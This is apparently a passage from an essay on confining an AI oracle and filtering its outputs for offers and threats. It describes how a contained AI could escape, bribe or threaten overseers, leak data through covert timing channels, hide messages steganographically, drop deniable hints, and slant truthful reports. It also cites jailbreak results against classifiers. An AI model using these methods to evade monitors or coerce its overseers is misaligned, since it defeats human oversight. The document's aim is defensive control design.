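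The design is more useful than its short answers suggest, because the reward can depend on human judgement. To find out which of several research projects is most promising, operators could fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this comparison to be entirely subjective. The oracle would then be rewarded for choosing projects that impress the judges, which may not be the ones that do the most good.

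### Answers that make themselves true

People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer before they score it, so the answer can change the result it is scored against. If the oracle names a company and investors buy its shares, the prediction may come true because the oracle made it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, avoids this by learning only from answers that nobody reads.

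Suppose company A's shares would rise by 5% and company B's by 3% if the oracle said nothing, and being named adds one percentage point. Naming B raises its gain only to 4%, so A is the best answer whichever company the oracle names. If being named adds four points instead, naming B makes it rise by 7% and overtake A. The oracle can then earn the full reward by naming either company, so it can choose which one prospers, and its score won't show how it used that choice.

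Armstrong and O'Rourke exclude such cases with a condition they call "top answer preserving". L includes a blank answer, ∅, which stands for giving no output. The condition holds if

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)),

with both sides taken over the answers o′ in L. Here E is the expected value and argmax picks out the answer with the highest expected reward. In words, the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent has to remain the best once people can hear it. An answer may change the world somewhat, as naming A does in the one-point case, provided it doesn't change which answer wins.

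The condition is hard to check because operators would need to know how people would react to every answer on the list, including answers the oracle never gives. They can be fairly confident in this check when the question is whether a mathematical statement is true, because nobody's reaction can change the answer. They should be much less confident when the question is about an election, a share price, or whether two rival teams will cooperate.

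### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Armstrong and O'Rourke use an example to show that a list of safe outputs can become unsafe when people combine its entries. Suppose operators trust messages of up to five bits, which can distinguish 32 options, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. Since 32 × 32 = 1,024, two oracles could each supply half of the answer. But someone may have checked all 32 outputs without checking the 1,024 pairs. If one pair forms a dangerous message, each oracle can supply its half, and both can gain from the escape that follows.

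Their remedy is to check and reward the first answer before asking for the second. For instance, engineers might be looking for one faulty component among 1,024, arranged in 32 racks of 32. The first oracle names a rack. The engineers test that rack, reward the oracle if the fault is there, and shut it down. They then ask a second oracle which component in the rack has failed. By then the first oracle has already received any reward it can get, so it gains nothing from helping to complete a message later.

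A ten-bit password is different, because nobody can test its first half on its own. Neither oracle would be rewarded until people had put the halves together, so each might do better by contributing to a dangerous message than by answering correctly. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can split into parts and verify one at a time. Many questions worth asking a superhuman oracle don't split this way. For example, people may not be able to tell whether a complicated plan works until every step is in place.

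Checking each part may also fail if oracles reason about one another. In *Oracle paper*, a forum discussion of the two designs, a commenter supposes that an oracle treats its own choice as evidence about what similar oracles have done. If it gives a dangerous output, it may conclude that an earlier oracle in the same position probably did too, and that somebody is therefore about to free it. Its choice thus raises its estimate of its chance of escaping within the current episode, even though it doesn't cause the earlier oracle's choice.

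Whether an AI would think this way depends on its theory of rational choice, and the commenter says only that a superintelligence might. The temptation to give a dangerous answer also depends on the rewards. If an honest answer earns 0.95, and a dangerous one earns at most 1 in the episode if the oracle escapes and nothing otherwise, the oracle would have to think escape at least 95% likely for the dangerous answer to be worth giving. If escape could earn it 1,000, a one-in-a-thousand chance would be enough. A firm cap on the reward for an episode would therefore weaken the objection, provided the AI couldn't remove the cap after escaping.

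### Could a yes/no oracle dictate a whole plan?

According to one forum argument, even a yes/no oracle is dangerous if people ask it enough questions. The oracle first answers correctly for long enough to win their trust. Any plan it wants them to carry out is a finite procedure, so it can be written as a string of zeros and ones. People could recover that string by asking "Is the first bit 1?", then about the second bit, and so on. If they trusted the oracle completely, they would then carry out the plan.

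An AI can encode a long message in a series of yes/no answers, because the format limits each answer to one bit but doesn't limit the total. A one-kilobyte program contains 8,192 bits, so a person asking one question a minute around the clock could extract it in under six days. A script could do so almost immediately.

But the argument works only if people ask for the bits and then act on the result. One reply was that nobody would ask such questions thousands of times, and that operators could easily forbid it. Another was that a malicious user might deliberately ask for a program to take over the world and then request each bit in turn. In that case the danger comes from a person who wants the AI's help, and a restricted format only slows that person down, so operators would need to control who can ask questions and how many.

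A more plausible danger is that the AI steers its overseers through ordinary answers, without a coded message. Suppose a laboratory asks an oracle over several years which projects to fund and which safeguards to keep. Each "yes" may look sensible even if the decisions together give the AI more influence. Twenty yes/no answers can lead people to any of about a million outcomes (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), especially if each answer affects what they ask next. Writing all the questions in advance prevents answers from affecting later questions, but it also prevents overseers from following up an unexpected answer, which is often how they would discover that something was wrong.

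The forum argument shows that operators need to limit the total number of bits across all answers, not just the size of each answer. It doesn't show that a short series of vetted questions is dangerous. It also has little bearing on bribery, because an oracle that needed thousands of answers to express an offer would depend on an overseer willing to decode it.

### Resets and fixed response times

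Resetting the AI after each answer removes its memory of earlier answers. This makes it harder to spread a message over many answers, since the AI can't track which part comes next. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also mention resets but warn that an AI could get around them in many ways and that the method suits only some kinds of system.

The easiest way around a reset is the question itself. If the engineers write "You told us the fault was in rack 7. Which component is it?", they have given the AI back the information they erased. Even with a neutral question, an AI that always reasons in the same way might work out how it would have answered earlier questions. The overseers also still remember all the answers and can put them together. A reset removes some of the AI's knowledge, whereas an episodic reward is meant to remove its motive, so operators have good reason to use both.

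The timing of an answer can also carry information. Computer scientists call this a covert channel, a route that nobody intended for communication. If an oracle can reply at any whole second within a minute, its choice of delay carries up to 5.9 bits, nearly four times as much as a three-way answer. Over twenty questions, the delays could carry 118 bits on top of the 31.7 in the answers.

Operators can stop the AI from sending information through the timing of its answers by holding every answer until a fixed time, such as exactly one hour after the question. If the AI hasn't finished by then, the mechanism should release "undetermined". Otherwise silence becomes a fourth possible answer and raises the capacity of twenty replies from 31.7 bits to 40. The deadline has to allow for the hardest question, so easy questions take just as long. Operators also need to hide other things the AI can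 vary, such as its use of memory or processing power, from anyone who might read meaning into them.

### Starting with the strictest level

Operators can relax the answer format in stages. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a protocol for confining an AI, with levels of permitted communication that range from none to unrestricted. According to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), the higher levels restrict inputs and outputs more. Operators start at the most restrictive level and confirm that it is safe. They then reset the AI, move down one level, and repeat until they reach the level they want.

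Yampolskiy favours an intermediate level based on "safe questions", which people could answer without the AI's help. In his example, a scientist has two possible cancer cures that look equally promising, and each would take about three years to develop and test. If the scientist starts with the wrong one, the cure still arrives, but three years late. The AI's advice on which to try first fits into a single bit. A group of experts would review each question for safety beforehand.

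This limits what a hostile AI can do, because people were already prepared to try either cure first. The AI could still do harm, since many people would die during three more years without a cure, but the scientist ran the same risk before asking. The rule is harder to apply when the options differ in ways the experts haven't noticed. If one cure had a side effect that appeared only after ten years, the experts could approve the question without knowing this, and an AI that did know could choose that cure.

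Moving down the levels is risky because good behaviour at one level is weak evidence of good behaviour at the next. An oracle that can answer only "yes" or "no" cannot write a bribe, so overseers would learn almost nothing from a year without bribes about what it would do with a paragraph. A capable AI might also behave well at the strict levels because it expected this to get it moved to a looser one. The reset would erase its memory of earlier tests, but it could still infer that it was being tested.

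One critic of the protocol doubted that anyone could construct safe questions for problems that mattered, and expected a determined superintelligence to make people gradually relax the rules. According to *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Nick Bostrom similarly argues that even minimal communication can't fully guarantee safety. Yampolskiy claims only that his protocol might delay the harm. Pressure to loosen it could also come from users, who will want to hear the reasons after an oracle has given them a thousand good one-word answers.

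## Can a program screen offers and threats out of ordinary text?

An oracle that explains its answers has to write ordinary prose, and a mechanism that only checks for permitted words can't screen prose. The operators need a program that interprets each passage and blocks it if it contains an offer or a threat. They first have to decide what counts as an offer or a threat, which philosophers have disputed since Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969).

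### Offers and threats have the same form

In both an offer and a threat, the speaker promises to do something if and only if the hearer acts in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Nozick tells offers and threats apart by comparing the proposal with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. Later writers compare the baseline with the outcome the hearer likes less. If that outcome is worse, the proposal is a threat, and otherwise it is an offer. The robber is making a threat because his victim would normally keep both her money and her life. A holiday package is an offer because a customer who turns it down goes without one, as she would have anyway.

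Suppose an oracle writes, "Give me another server and I'll finish the flood forecast." If the oracle normally finishes a forecast every week, withholding one would leave its overseers worse off than usual, so the sentence is a threat. If it has never produced a forecast and nobody expected one, the same sentence is an offer. A program can't classify the sentence without knowing what the oracle usually does.

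The baseline is ambiguous. Nozick imagines a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and proposes to spare him if he does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick's solution is to use whichever baseline the hearer prefers. Michael Gorr wanted the hearer's preferences to decide every case, but most people would prefer free electricity, so a utility that proposed to cut off a customer for not paying would be making a coercive threat. Alan Wertheimer asks instead whether the hearer would end up worse off than they ought to be, and whether they have any reasonable choice but to give in. Harry Frankfurt objected that normal expectations are too unstable to use. A course handout on his reply, *Coercion* (2026), gives the example of a merchant who raises his prices, which leaves customers worse off than before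 but is a poorer offer, not a threat.

Operators who want to block both offers and threats can leave most of the dispute over how the two differ unsettled, because in both cases the AI asks for something in return for what it will or won't do. The dispute matters more if they want to allow some fair trades. David Zimmerman describes an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute person on an island while preventing her from building a boat to leave. A contained AI could similarly supply a faulty design and later offer the correction in exchange for more memory. A program that had no information about where the fault came from would classify this as a helpful offer.

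### When a warning is also a threat

Operators need to separate threats from warnings because they want to receive warnings, such as one that a bridge is about to fail. An earlier handout from the same course, also called *Coercion* (2026), discusses an example from Nozick in which someone shouts "One more step, and you are dead!" The speaker means that he will shoot. The hearer notices a rock hanging dangerously overhead, takes the words as a warning about the rock, and stops. Nozick concludes that the speaker has not coerced him, because coercion requires the hearer to know that he faces a threat.

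A contained AI might control a harm outside its box through work that people already use. The table gives three sentences that could each be either a warning or a threat.

| What the AI writes | A warning if | A threat if |
|---|---|---|
| "If you switch me off tonight, the hospital's rota software will fail tomorrow." | the software's human authors left a fault that the AI corrects each night | the AI wrote the software to fail without it |
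| "If you reject my new design, patients will die." | the existing machine is dangerous | the AI sabotaged the existing machine when it chose the settings |
| "If you bring in another model, the customer records will leak." | the other model has a security flaw | the AI has arranged the leak |

The text alone doesn't reveal which column applies. To find out, somebody would have to inspect the software, the machine or the other model.

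American labour law has a similar problem, because employers may predict what a union will do to their business but may not threaten their workers. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co* (1969), a prediction must rest on objective fact and concern probable consequences beyond the employer's control, or report a decision already made to close the plant. One company in the case had told its workers that the union would probably have to strike and that a strike would probably shut the plant. The court upheld a finding that this was a threat, partly because of facts missing from the company's leaflets. The company had no support for assuming that a strike was necessary, and it admitted it had no basis for blaming unions for other closures in the area.

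A threat may also be spread over several messages. Lawrence Wallace, arguing against an employer before the U.S. Supreme Court, said the law did not require a threat to use any particular words or fit within a single communication. A filter that judges each output separately could therefore let through a complaint on Monday and a demand on Tuesday that together amount to a threat.

Nozick uses motive to decide whether an employer who says the plant will close if workers unionize is making a threat or giving a warning. It is a threat if the employer would rather stay open but commits to closing to deter a union vote, and a warning if the employer would prefer to close and announces this only to inform the workers. The case of an employer who would close anyway but announces it to influence the vote is disputed. If the test is whether the speaker controls the harm, all three are threats, since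 the employer could keep the plant open. That test is simpler for a program to apply, but it would also classify an oracle's truthful report, "If you install this update, I will start refusing medical questions," as a threat.

Anderson's *On the Immorality of Threatening* distinguishes a warning, which reports a situation that exists anyway, from a threat, which creates one. He also considers false warnings, in which the speaker invents a danger from somewhere else. An oracle could write that a rival laboratory's AI will release a virus on Friday unless somebody lets the oracle out to stop it. The oracle claims no control over the virus, so a filter that looked only for threats might pass the message. In *National Labor Relations Board v. C. J. Pearson Co.* (1969), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that employers may not make baseless predictions of this kind, even without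 threatening retaliation. A filter that followed the court's rule would have to check the AI's facts as well as its wording.

Operators could avoid these questions with a cruder rule that flags any passage linking a benefit or harm to a decision about the AI. It would catch the virus story and the first and third sentences in the table, regardless of who controlled the harm. It would also block honest warnings on the same subjects, and it would miss the second sentence, which is only a request for approval of a design.

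The program also has to distinguish the AI's own offers and threats from text about other people's. A history of kidnapping or a contract with a penalty clause may contain many conditional threats. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, that screens requests to AI models. Topics such as violence and cyber abuse include both harmful and legitimate requests. The developers write rules for both kinds before generating any training data, so that the rules against harmful help also protect uses such as journalism and support for victims. A filter for overseers would need similar rules to let through a summary of a ransom negotiation.

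### A million outputs

Suppose an AI produces a million outputs, 100 of which contain an offer or a threat. A filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 99 outputs that contain an offer or a threat, along with 9,999 harmless ones, and lets one offer or threat through. Although the filter is right 99% of the time, only about one in a hundred blocked outputs contains an offer or a threat, because offers and threats are so rare.

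If each of the 100 appeals has an independent 1% chance of getting through, one arrives on average, and the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Whether the AI would find that worthwhile depends on the break-even leak rate. The table shows how the results change with the filter's error rates.

| Appeals caught | Harmless outputs wrongly flagged | Harmless outputs blocked | Chance that at least one appeal arrives |
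|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9,999 | 63% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 500 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 9,999 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 5% | 49,995 | 1% |

In practice, the two error rates are linked, even though they are separate in the arithmetic. A classifier usually gives each text a score, and operators choose the score at which to block it. If they lower that threshold to catch more offers and threats, they also block more harmless outputs.

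A real filter's failures are unlikely to be independent. If an AI sends the same sentence 100 times, a filter that always treats identical text alike will stop every copy or none. An AI that varies its wording gets closer to 100 separate chances, and if it learns which version got through, it can keep using that one. This is another reason not to tell it which messages the filter blocked.

Adding a second filter with the same error rates would cut the leak rate to 0.01% if the two failed independently. It would also nearly double the number of harmless outputs blocked, to about 19,900. Two filters with similar training probably miss many of the same appeals, so the real improvement would be smaller.

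### Who reads the blocked outputs?

Operators will want to recover the 9,999 harmless outputs, but anyone who reads everything the filter blocked will also read 99 appeals. Reading all 10,098 outputs at a minute each would take about 168 hours. Even a spot check is risky, because a person who reads 100 blocked outputs at random has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one appeal. That is about the same as the chance that at least one of the original 100 appeals gets past the filter.

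The simplest alternative is to delete whatever the filter blocks. Nobody reads the blocked offers and threats, but harmless outputs blocked by mistake are lost too, and the operators never find out whether the AI has been threatening them. They can still estimate how often the filter makes mistakes by running it on text that people wrote, which is safe to read. They shouldn't automatically ask the AI to try again after each deletion, because that gives it another chance to get an offer or threat through and shows it that the last wording failed.

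Automatic rewriting would save more of the useful content. A second program could keep the flood forecast and remove the request for a server. But it has to recognise the request to remove it, and if it fails, it may restate the demand in neutral language, such as "The forecast will be complete when another server is available." The overseer would then read the oracle's demand as a technical fact. Rewriting can also alter a figure or drop a condition, and nobody can check for these errors without reading the original.

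The operators could instead give the blocked outputs to reviewers who have no authority over the AI. These reviewers can't grant it access or computing time, so it has less to gain by bribing them. But they can still release its messages or talk to the overseers, and the AI may ask them only to mark an output harmless. As a precaution, the operators could let reviewers report only what kind of mistake the filter made, so that engineers could correct the filter without anyone releasing the original output. The AI could still frighten reviewers by threatening their families, so this arrangement shifts risk from the overseers to the reviewers.

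A machine can also do the reviewing. If a classifier that uses little compute flags a lot of text and a more accurate one checks only the flagged text, the system can recover many harmless outputs without anyone reading an appeal. The second classifier will make mistakes too, but its decision can be final.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has built and tested similar filters to stop people obtaining information about weapons from its models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, explaining school chemistry is permitted, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. A language model writes many examples of both, and the researchers add variety by having them translated and paraphrased. They then train one classifier to read users' requests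 and another to read the model's replies. The second updates its estimate of the danger after every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

About 183 active testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get an early version to answer ten forbidden questions. None found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty, in which people earn money for finding flaws, had found one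 universal jailbreak, one that works across many questions.

Further testing showed that judging requests and replies separately was a mistake, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that reads each reply together with the request. A filter for an oracle would need to do the same, since even a "yes" can be an offer if the question proposed a bargain.

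Reading both together took 50% more computation than the earlier design, so Cunningham and colleagues added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to a second classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the guarded model's internal activity. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage during a month's trial. The probe was useful alongside a separate classifier because their errors overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

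| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and reply | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

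A serious weakness here means a technique that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The final version has the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but that rate is based on a single discovery. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 5 or 6 in 198,000, which would be worse than the earlier design's. There is better evidence that the final version needs little extra computation and refuses few requests. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1%, and a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean about 500 mistaken blocks in a million outputs, compared with 10,000 in the example above.

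These results apply only in part to a filter for overseers. Anthropic's systems block harmful content that people have asked for, whereas a filter for overseers would block threats that they have not asked for and that the AI itself is trying to send. The tests don't show whether a hostile model could hide its intentions from a probe of its own activity, and the classifiers were not trained to recognise offers or threats. Sharma and colleagues say that developers can rewrite the constitution to cover new dangers, including misaligned models, so the method may transfer better than the test results.

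The figures also rest on a lenient definition of success. Someone who wants to make a weapon needs detailed answers to many questions, so a classifier succeeds if it cuts off most of those answers, but an offer can be complete in one sentence. In tests of the early version, a software flaw let through as many as 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, roughly a paragraph and long enough for a bribe. Even without the flaw, a user can read whatever the model wrote before the classifier stopped it. A filter for overseers should hold each output until it has checked the whole text, although readers would wait longer.

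The rate of serious weaknesses counts techniques that worked on most of the questions, not single harmful replies, so it isn't a leak rate either. The closest thing to a leak rate comes from a test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, in which the best probe used alone missed about 1.4%. A filter that missed appeals at that rate would have a 76% chance of letting at least one through in 100 independent attempts.

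### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Better engineering might reduce these errors, but two mathematical results appear to set limits. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* proves that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. For any program T, one can write a new program that first runs T and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if T stops, so a perfect detector of harm would reveal whether T stops, contradicting Turing's result.

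The proof concerns what programs do when they run, whereas a filter for prose reads a text of limited length. There are finitely many texts of up to 1,000 characters, so a list of those that contain offers could exist in principle, although nobody could compile it. The proof is more relevant to an oracle that writes software, because the filter would have to judge what the software will do. The proof also applies only to control strategies that stop every harmful action and allow all others, so it doesn't rule out a filter that sometimes blocks harmless output.

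*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for any language model there is another, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful by some measure but which no filter with limited computing time can distinguish from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The paper also proves a related limit for filters that edit a model's prompts instead of rejecting them. Automatic rewriting of outputs may face a similar limit, but that theorem doesn't cover it.

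The result shows that such models can exist, but a model produced by ordinary training may not resemble them. Ball and colleagues accept that some of the models in their proofs are contrived, but reply that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real attacks, including the theft of more than $60 million from users of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum in 2016.

They also note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem matters when harm is hard to recognise, as in a complicated business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. Most explicit offers and threats are closer to the easy case. By Nozick's condition, a threat can coerce an overseer only if the overseer recognises it. If a person can do that in a few seconds, a language model probably can too. The theorem is more worrying for false warnings, for advice that serves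 the AI without asking for anything, and for steganography, which means hiding a message in ordinary-looking text.

### Blocking whatever the filter cannot certify

Neither proof rules out a filter that rejects everything it can't certify as safe. At the extreme, such a filter rejects every output and so never lets an offer or threat through. Ball and colleagues, discussing filters for prompts, set this case aside as trivial and require the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability. An operator who cares enough about safety doesn't have to adopt that requirement.

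Their theorem about outputs implies a tradeoff, because a filter that can't distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones has to accept both at practically the same rate. A filter that passed 90% of harmless reports would also pass about 90% of harmful ones. To pass only 1% of the harmful reports, it would have to reject about 99% of the harmless ones. An early version of Anthropic's filter refused 44% of ordinary traffic because its designers had put robustness first, and even then it didn't certify any output as harmless.

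Operators can screen an output more effectively if they have an independent way to check it. A program can verify a mathematical proof in a formal language and delete any comments the AI has added. It can pass a table of flood forecasts if every cell contains a number within an agreed range. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* objects that formal verification works only for restricted kinds of program, while people want a superintelligence to help with problems such as epidemics and poverty. Doctors carrying out a plan against an epidemic will want to know why it should work, and a proof checker cannot verify an explanation written in ordinary prose.

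## Can a hidden or indirect appeal get past the filter?

An AI might use steganography to hide an offer in a harmless-looking report. It might also influence its overseers without a hidden message, through the facts it selects and the quality of its work. Computer scientists have studied hidden messages since the 1970s, and nearly all their results assume that the recipient knows how to read such messages.

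### Confining a program

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. For example, a company using an outside firm's tax software might want to be sure that the software doesn't send the company's accounts back to the firm. Even if the software can't send messages, it could encode figures from the accounts in the bill, because the firm has to receive a copy. It could also vary how much it calculates and reads from disk, so that another program on the same computer could detect the changes in speed. That signal would be noisy, but Lampson points out that suitable coding can make it reliable as long as the effect isn't zero.

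Lampson's remedy is "masking", in which the customer decides in advance everything the program puts into such channels. The bill then works like a purchase order, in which the customer states the price and the vendor can refuse the job. Operators could similarly fix the length of an oracle's reports so that the length can't carry a signal. Masking everything may take a lot of resources, so Lampson suggests limiting the size of the leak instead. Restricting the form of the bill, for instance, cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

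Lampson also says that if a confined program calls a program the customer doesn't trust, the customer has to confine the called program too. By the same rule, if a second AI reads an oracle's reports, operators have to control what the second AI can say and do.

The tax firm in this example wrote the program and is waiting for the data, so it knows the code. An oracle has no such partner unless somebody has arranged one.

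### Prisoners and a warden

In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who want to plan an escape but can communicate only through a warden who reads every message. The problem came from work on a nuclear test ban, under which a country hosting monitoring equipment would want to check that the equipment sent only the agreed data.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains how such a check can fail. Suppose every message has two encrypted versions that decrypt to the same text. The host country can decrypt either version and find nothing unusual, but a receiver who knows that one version stands for 0 and the other for 1 learns an extra bit. Simmons found that digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, can hide far more. In two signature schemes, a signed message could carry as many hidden bits as open ones. The receiver could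 read the hidden bits only with a secret number that the sender had shared beforehand.

Christian Cachin, another cryptographer, later proposed a way to measure how well a message is hidden. Let P(x) be the probability that an honest sender writes the text x, and Q(x) the probability that a sender with a hidden message writes it. Cachin's measure is the relative entropy,

D = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)),

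added up over all possible texts. If D is zero, the two kinds of sender write in exactly the same way, and no warden can tell them apart, however powerful the warden's computers.

Suppose an honest oracle uses "but" and "however" equally often where either would do. If a hidden message changes the split to 60 and 40, D is about 0.03 bits per choice. After 100 independent choices the total is about 2.9 bits, and the evidence will typically favour the right conclusion by between 7 and 8 to 1. A bias too small to notice in one report can therefore look suspicious over a year of reports.

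But the warden has to know how an honest sender would write. A prison warden can study other prisoners' letters, whereas the operators of a new AI may have no sample they can trust, because the AI could have been hiding messages from the start. Cachin's model also assumes that the sender and receiver share a secret key.

### How a secret key hides a message

Cachin's definition allows the warden unlimited computing power. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, assume a warden with limited computing power, which makes hiding easier. In their basic method, the prisoners' shared key assigns every possible passage a value of 0 or 1 that looks random to anyone else. To send a 1, a prisoner writes a natural passage. If its value turns out to be 0, the prisoner writes another and sends that one, whatever its value. The probability that the receiver gets the right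 bit is

1/2 + d/4,

where d is the probability that two natural drafts differ. If there are two equally natural wordings, d is 1/2 and the receiver gets the right bit 62.5% of the time. The prisoners then use an error-correcting code, which adds enough repetition for the receiver to repair the mistakes. If there is only one natural wording, d is zero and the receiver might as well toss a coin.

Hopper and colleagues prove that a warden who could detect these messages could also break the cryptography behind the key. They conclude that secure steganography is possible if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist.

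The proof assumes that the sender can produce independent natural drafts on demand. Hopper and colleagues call this the weakest point of their methods, since a human prisoner may be unable to do so and a real warden would exploit that. The assumption seems less demanding for a language model, which can draft the same paragraph many times.

The prisoners don't always need to share a secret beforehand. Backes and Cachin, in *Public-Key Steganography with Active Attacks*, analyse systems in which the receiver publishes one key and keeps another private. Anyone who sees the public key can use it to send the receiver a hidden message, but there still has to be a receiver who holds the private key and knows to look.

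### A code the overseer cannot read

A threat doesn't frighten an overseer who can't decode it. If a flood report contains the words "restore my access or the pumps will fail" in a cipher, the overseer sees only the flood report. Proofs that hidden messages can escape detection therefore don't show that an AI could use them to coerce its overseers, because it would also need somebody who could decode them.

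An accomplice on the staff who has the right key could read a message hidden in the AI's outputs. The accomplice already wants to hear from the AI, so the message would help the two of them coordinate. But the accomplice could then repeat a threat to an overseer in conversation, which a filter on the AI's outputs wouldn't catch. Operators can reduce this risk by limiting who sees even harmless-looking reports. They also need to control what goes into the questions put to the AI, since an outsider could use one to supply a public key.

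Another AI might be better than a person at helping a hidden appeal get past the filter. Two copies of the same model are close to Shannon's identical twins, so they might attach the same meaning to a pattern without having agreed on it. If a second copy summarises the oracle's reports for overseers, it could turn a hidden demand into a plain sentence after the filter has approved the original. Operators should therefore filter whatever the overseers finally read.

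An overseer who searches a report for hidden messages can end up receiving a threat that the filter missed. Hopper and colleagues mention love letters in which the first character of each sentence spelled out a secret. An AI might even choose a code that a curious person would easily spot but that the filter wasn't built to look for. It is safer to have a program search and report only that it found something.

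### Hints that need no code

Schelling quotes the sociologist Erving Goffman on "deniable communication", a kind of message that needs no secret key. People hint at things through innuendo, ambiguity, well-timed pauses and jokes. The speaker doesn't admit to having said anything, and the listener is entitled to act as though nothing was said.

An overseer whose daughter has a rare kidney disease might ask an oracle how the laboratory should divide its computing time. Suppose the reply mentions that disease as one problem that could be solved with a larger share. A filter would treat this as a routine example, as would her colleagues, but she might read it as an offer. Her knowledge of her daughter's illness serves as the secret key, but the hint depends on the AI knowing about the illness too.

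Operators can make hints harder for the AI to write by keeping the overseers' names and circumstances out of its training data and questions. If they changed the staff often, some hints would reach the wrong reader. They could also give the filter a list of each overseer's worries to check outputs against, but that list would be extremely useful to the AI if it ever saw it.

Hints have drawbacks for the AI too. A hint can convey little about the terms, and little evidence that the AI has committed itself to anything. If the overseer does nothing, the AI can't tell whether she refused or missed the hint, so it has less reason to carry out a threat. Hints therefore suit offers better than threats. But they also make any penalty for making offers harder to enforce, since the operators would have to show that an ordinary example was meant as an offer.

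### Leaving less room to hide

If an AI can express the same answer in many ways, its choice among them can carry a message. Operators can reduce that choice by requiring one standard form for each answer. For a flood forecast, the form might be a table with the rivers in alphabetical order, water levels to the nearest 10 centimetres, and no comments. Two AIs that agreed about the water levels would then produce identical tables, and neither could use the order of the rows as a code.

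A standard form still lets the oracle choose the content of its answer. An oracle that expects a river to reach 3.4 metres could write 3.5 to send a signal, and nobody could distinguish this from an ordinary error. Rounding to the nearest half-metre would leave less room for such signals, but it might hide the difference between a wet field and a flooded street. Standard forms also work badly for prose, because no rule determines a single correct wording for an explanation.

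For prose, operators can have a separate system reword everything. According to Hopper and colleagues, replacing every message with a fresh one drawn from ordinary traffic destroys whatever was hidden. Hidden content may survive more limited changes. If the changes have a 10% chance of spoiling each hidden bit, a sender can send every bit five times and let the receiver take the majority. Each bit then fails less than 1% of the time, though the message needs five times as much text.

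A system that changes nearly every word but preserves the meaning would stop most codes based on wording, but not a code based on which facts the AI included or the order of its points, unless it changed those too. In one story, a postal censor changed a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased", then intercepted the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The change revealed the censor because the receiver was expecting a particular word.

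Wartime censors went further and sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random. Operators could do the same to an oracle's reports, but a deleted sentence might be the one that said a treatment was unsafe for children. Rewording can keep that warning, but it may do little against hints, since a faithful paraphrase of the kidney example would still mention the disease. The rewording system should be unrelated to the AI it checks, because otherwise it could be the accomplice that reads the code.

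Another defence is to have the AI supply several acceptable answers and show the overseers one at random. If only one of eight answers carries a signal, the signal has a 12.5% chance of reaching them. But the AI could put the same signal in all eight. Eight designs for a water-treatment plant, for instance, might all rely on the same insecure control software.

Operators could avoid this by getting the alternatives from independent systems. A random draw would then remove the AI's control over the result, but also any benefit from its judgement about which design was best. Random choice is therefore most useful for details that don't matter to anyone, such as which of two equivalent suppliers comes first in a list.

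### True answers that point one way

An AI can influence a decision without using a code, by choosing which facts to report. If asked to compare two designs for a hospital scanner, it could list four real faults in one and only the least serious fault in the other. A filter that checked facts would pass the report because every sentence would be true, and the report would contain no offer or threat to detect.

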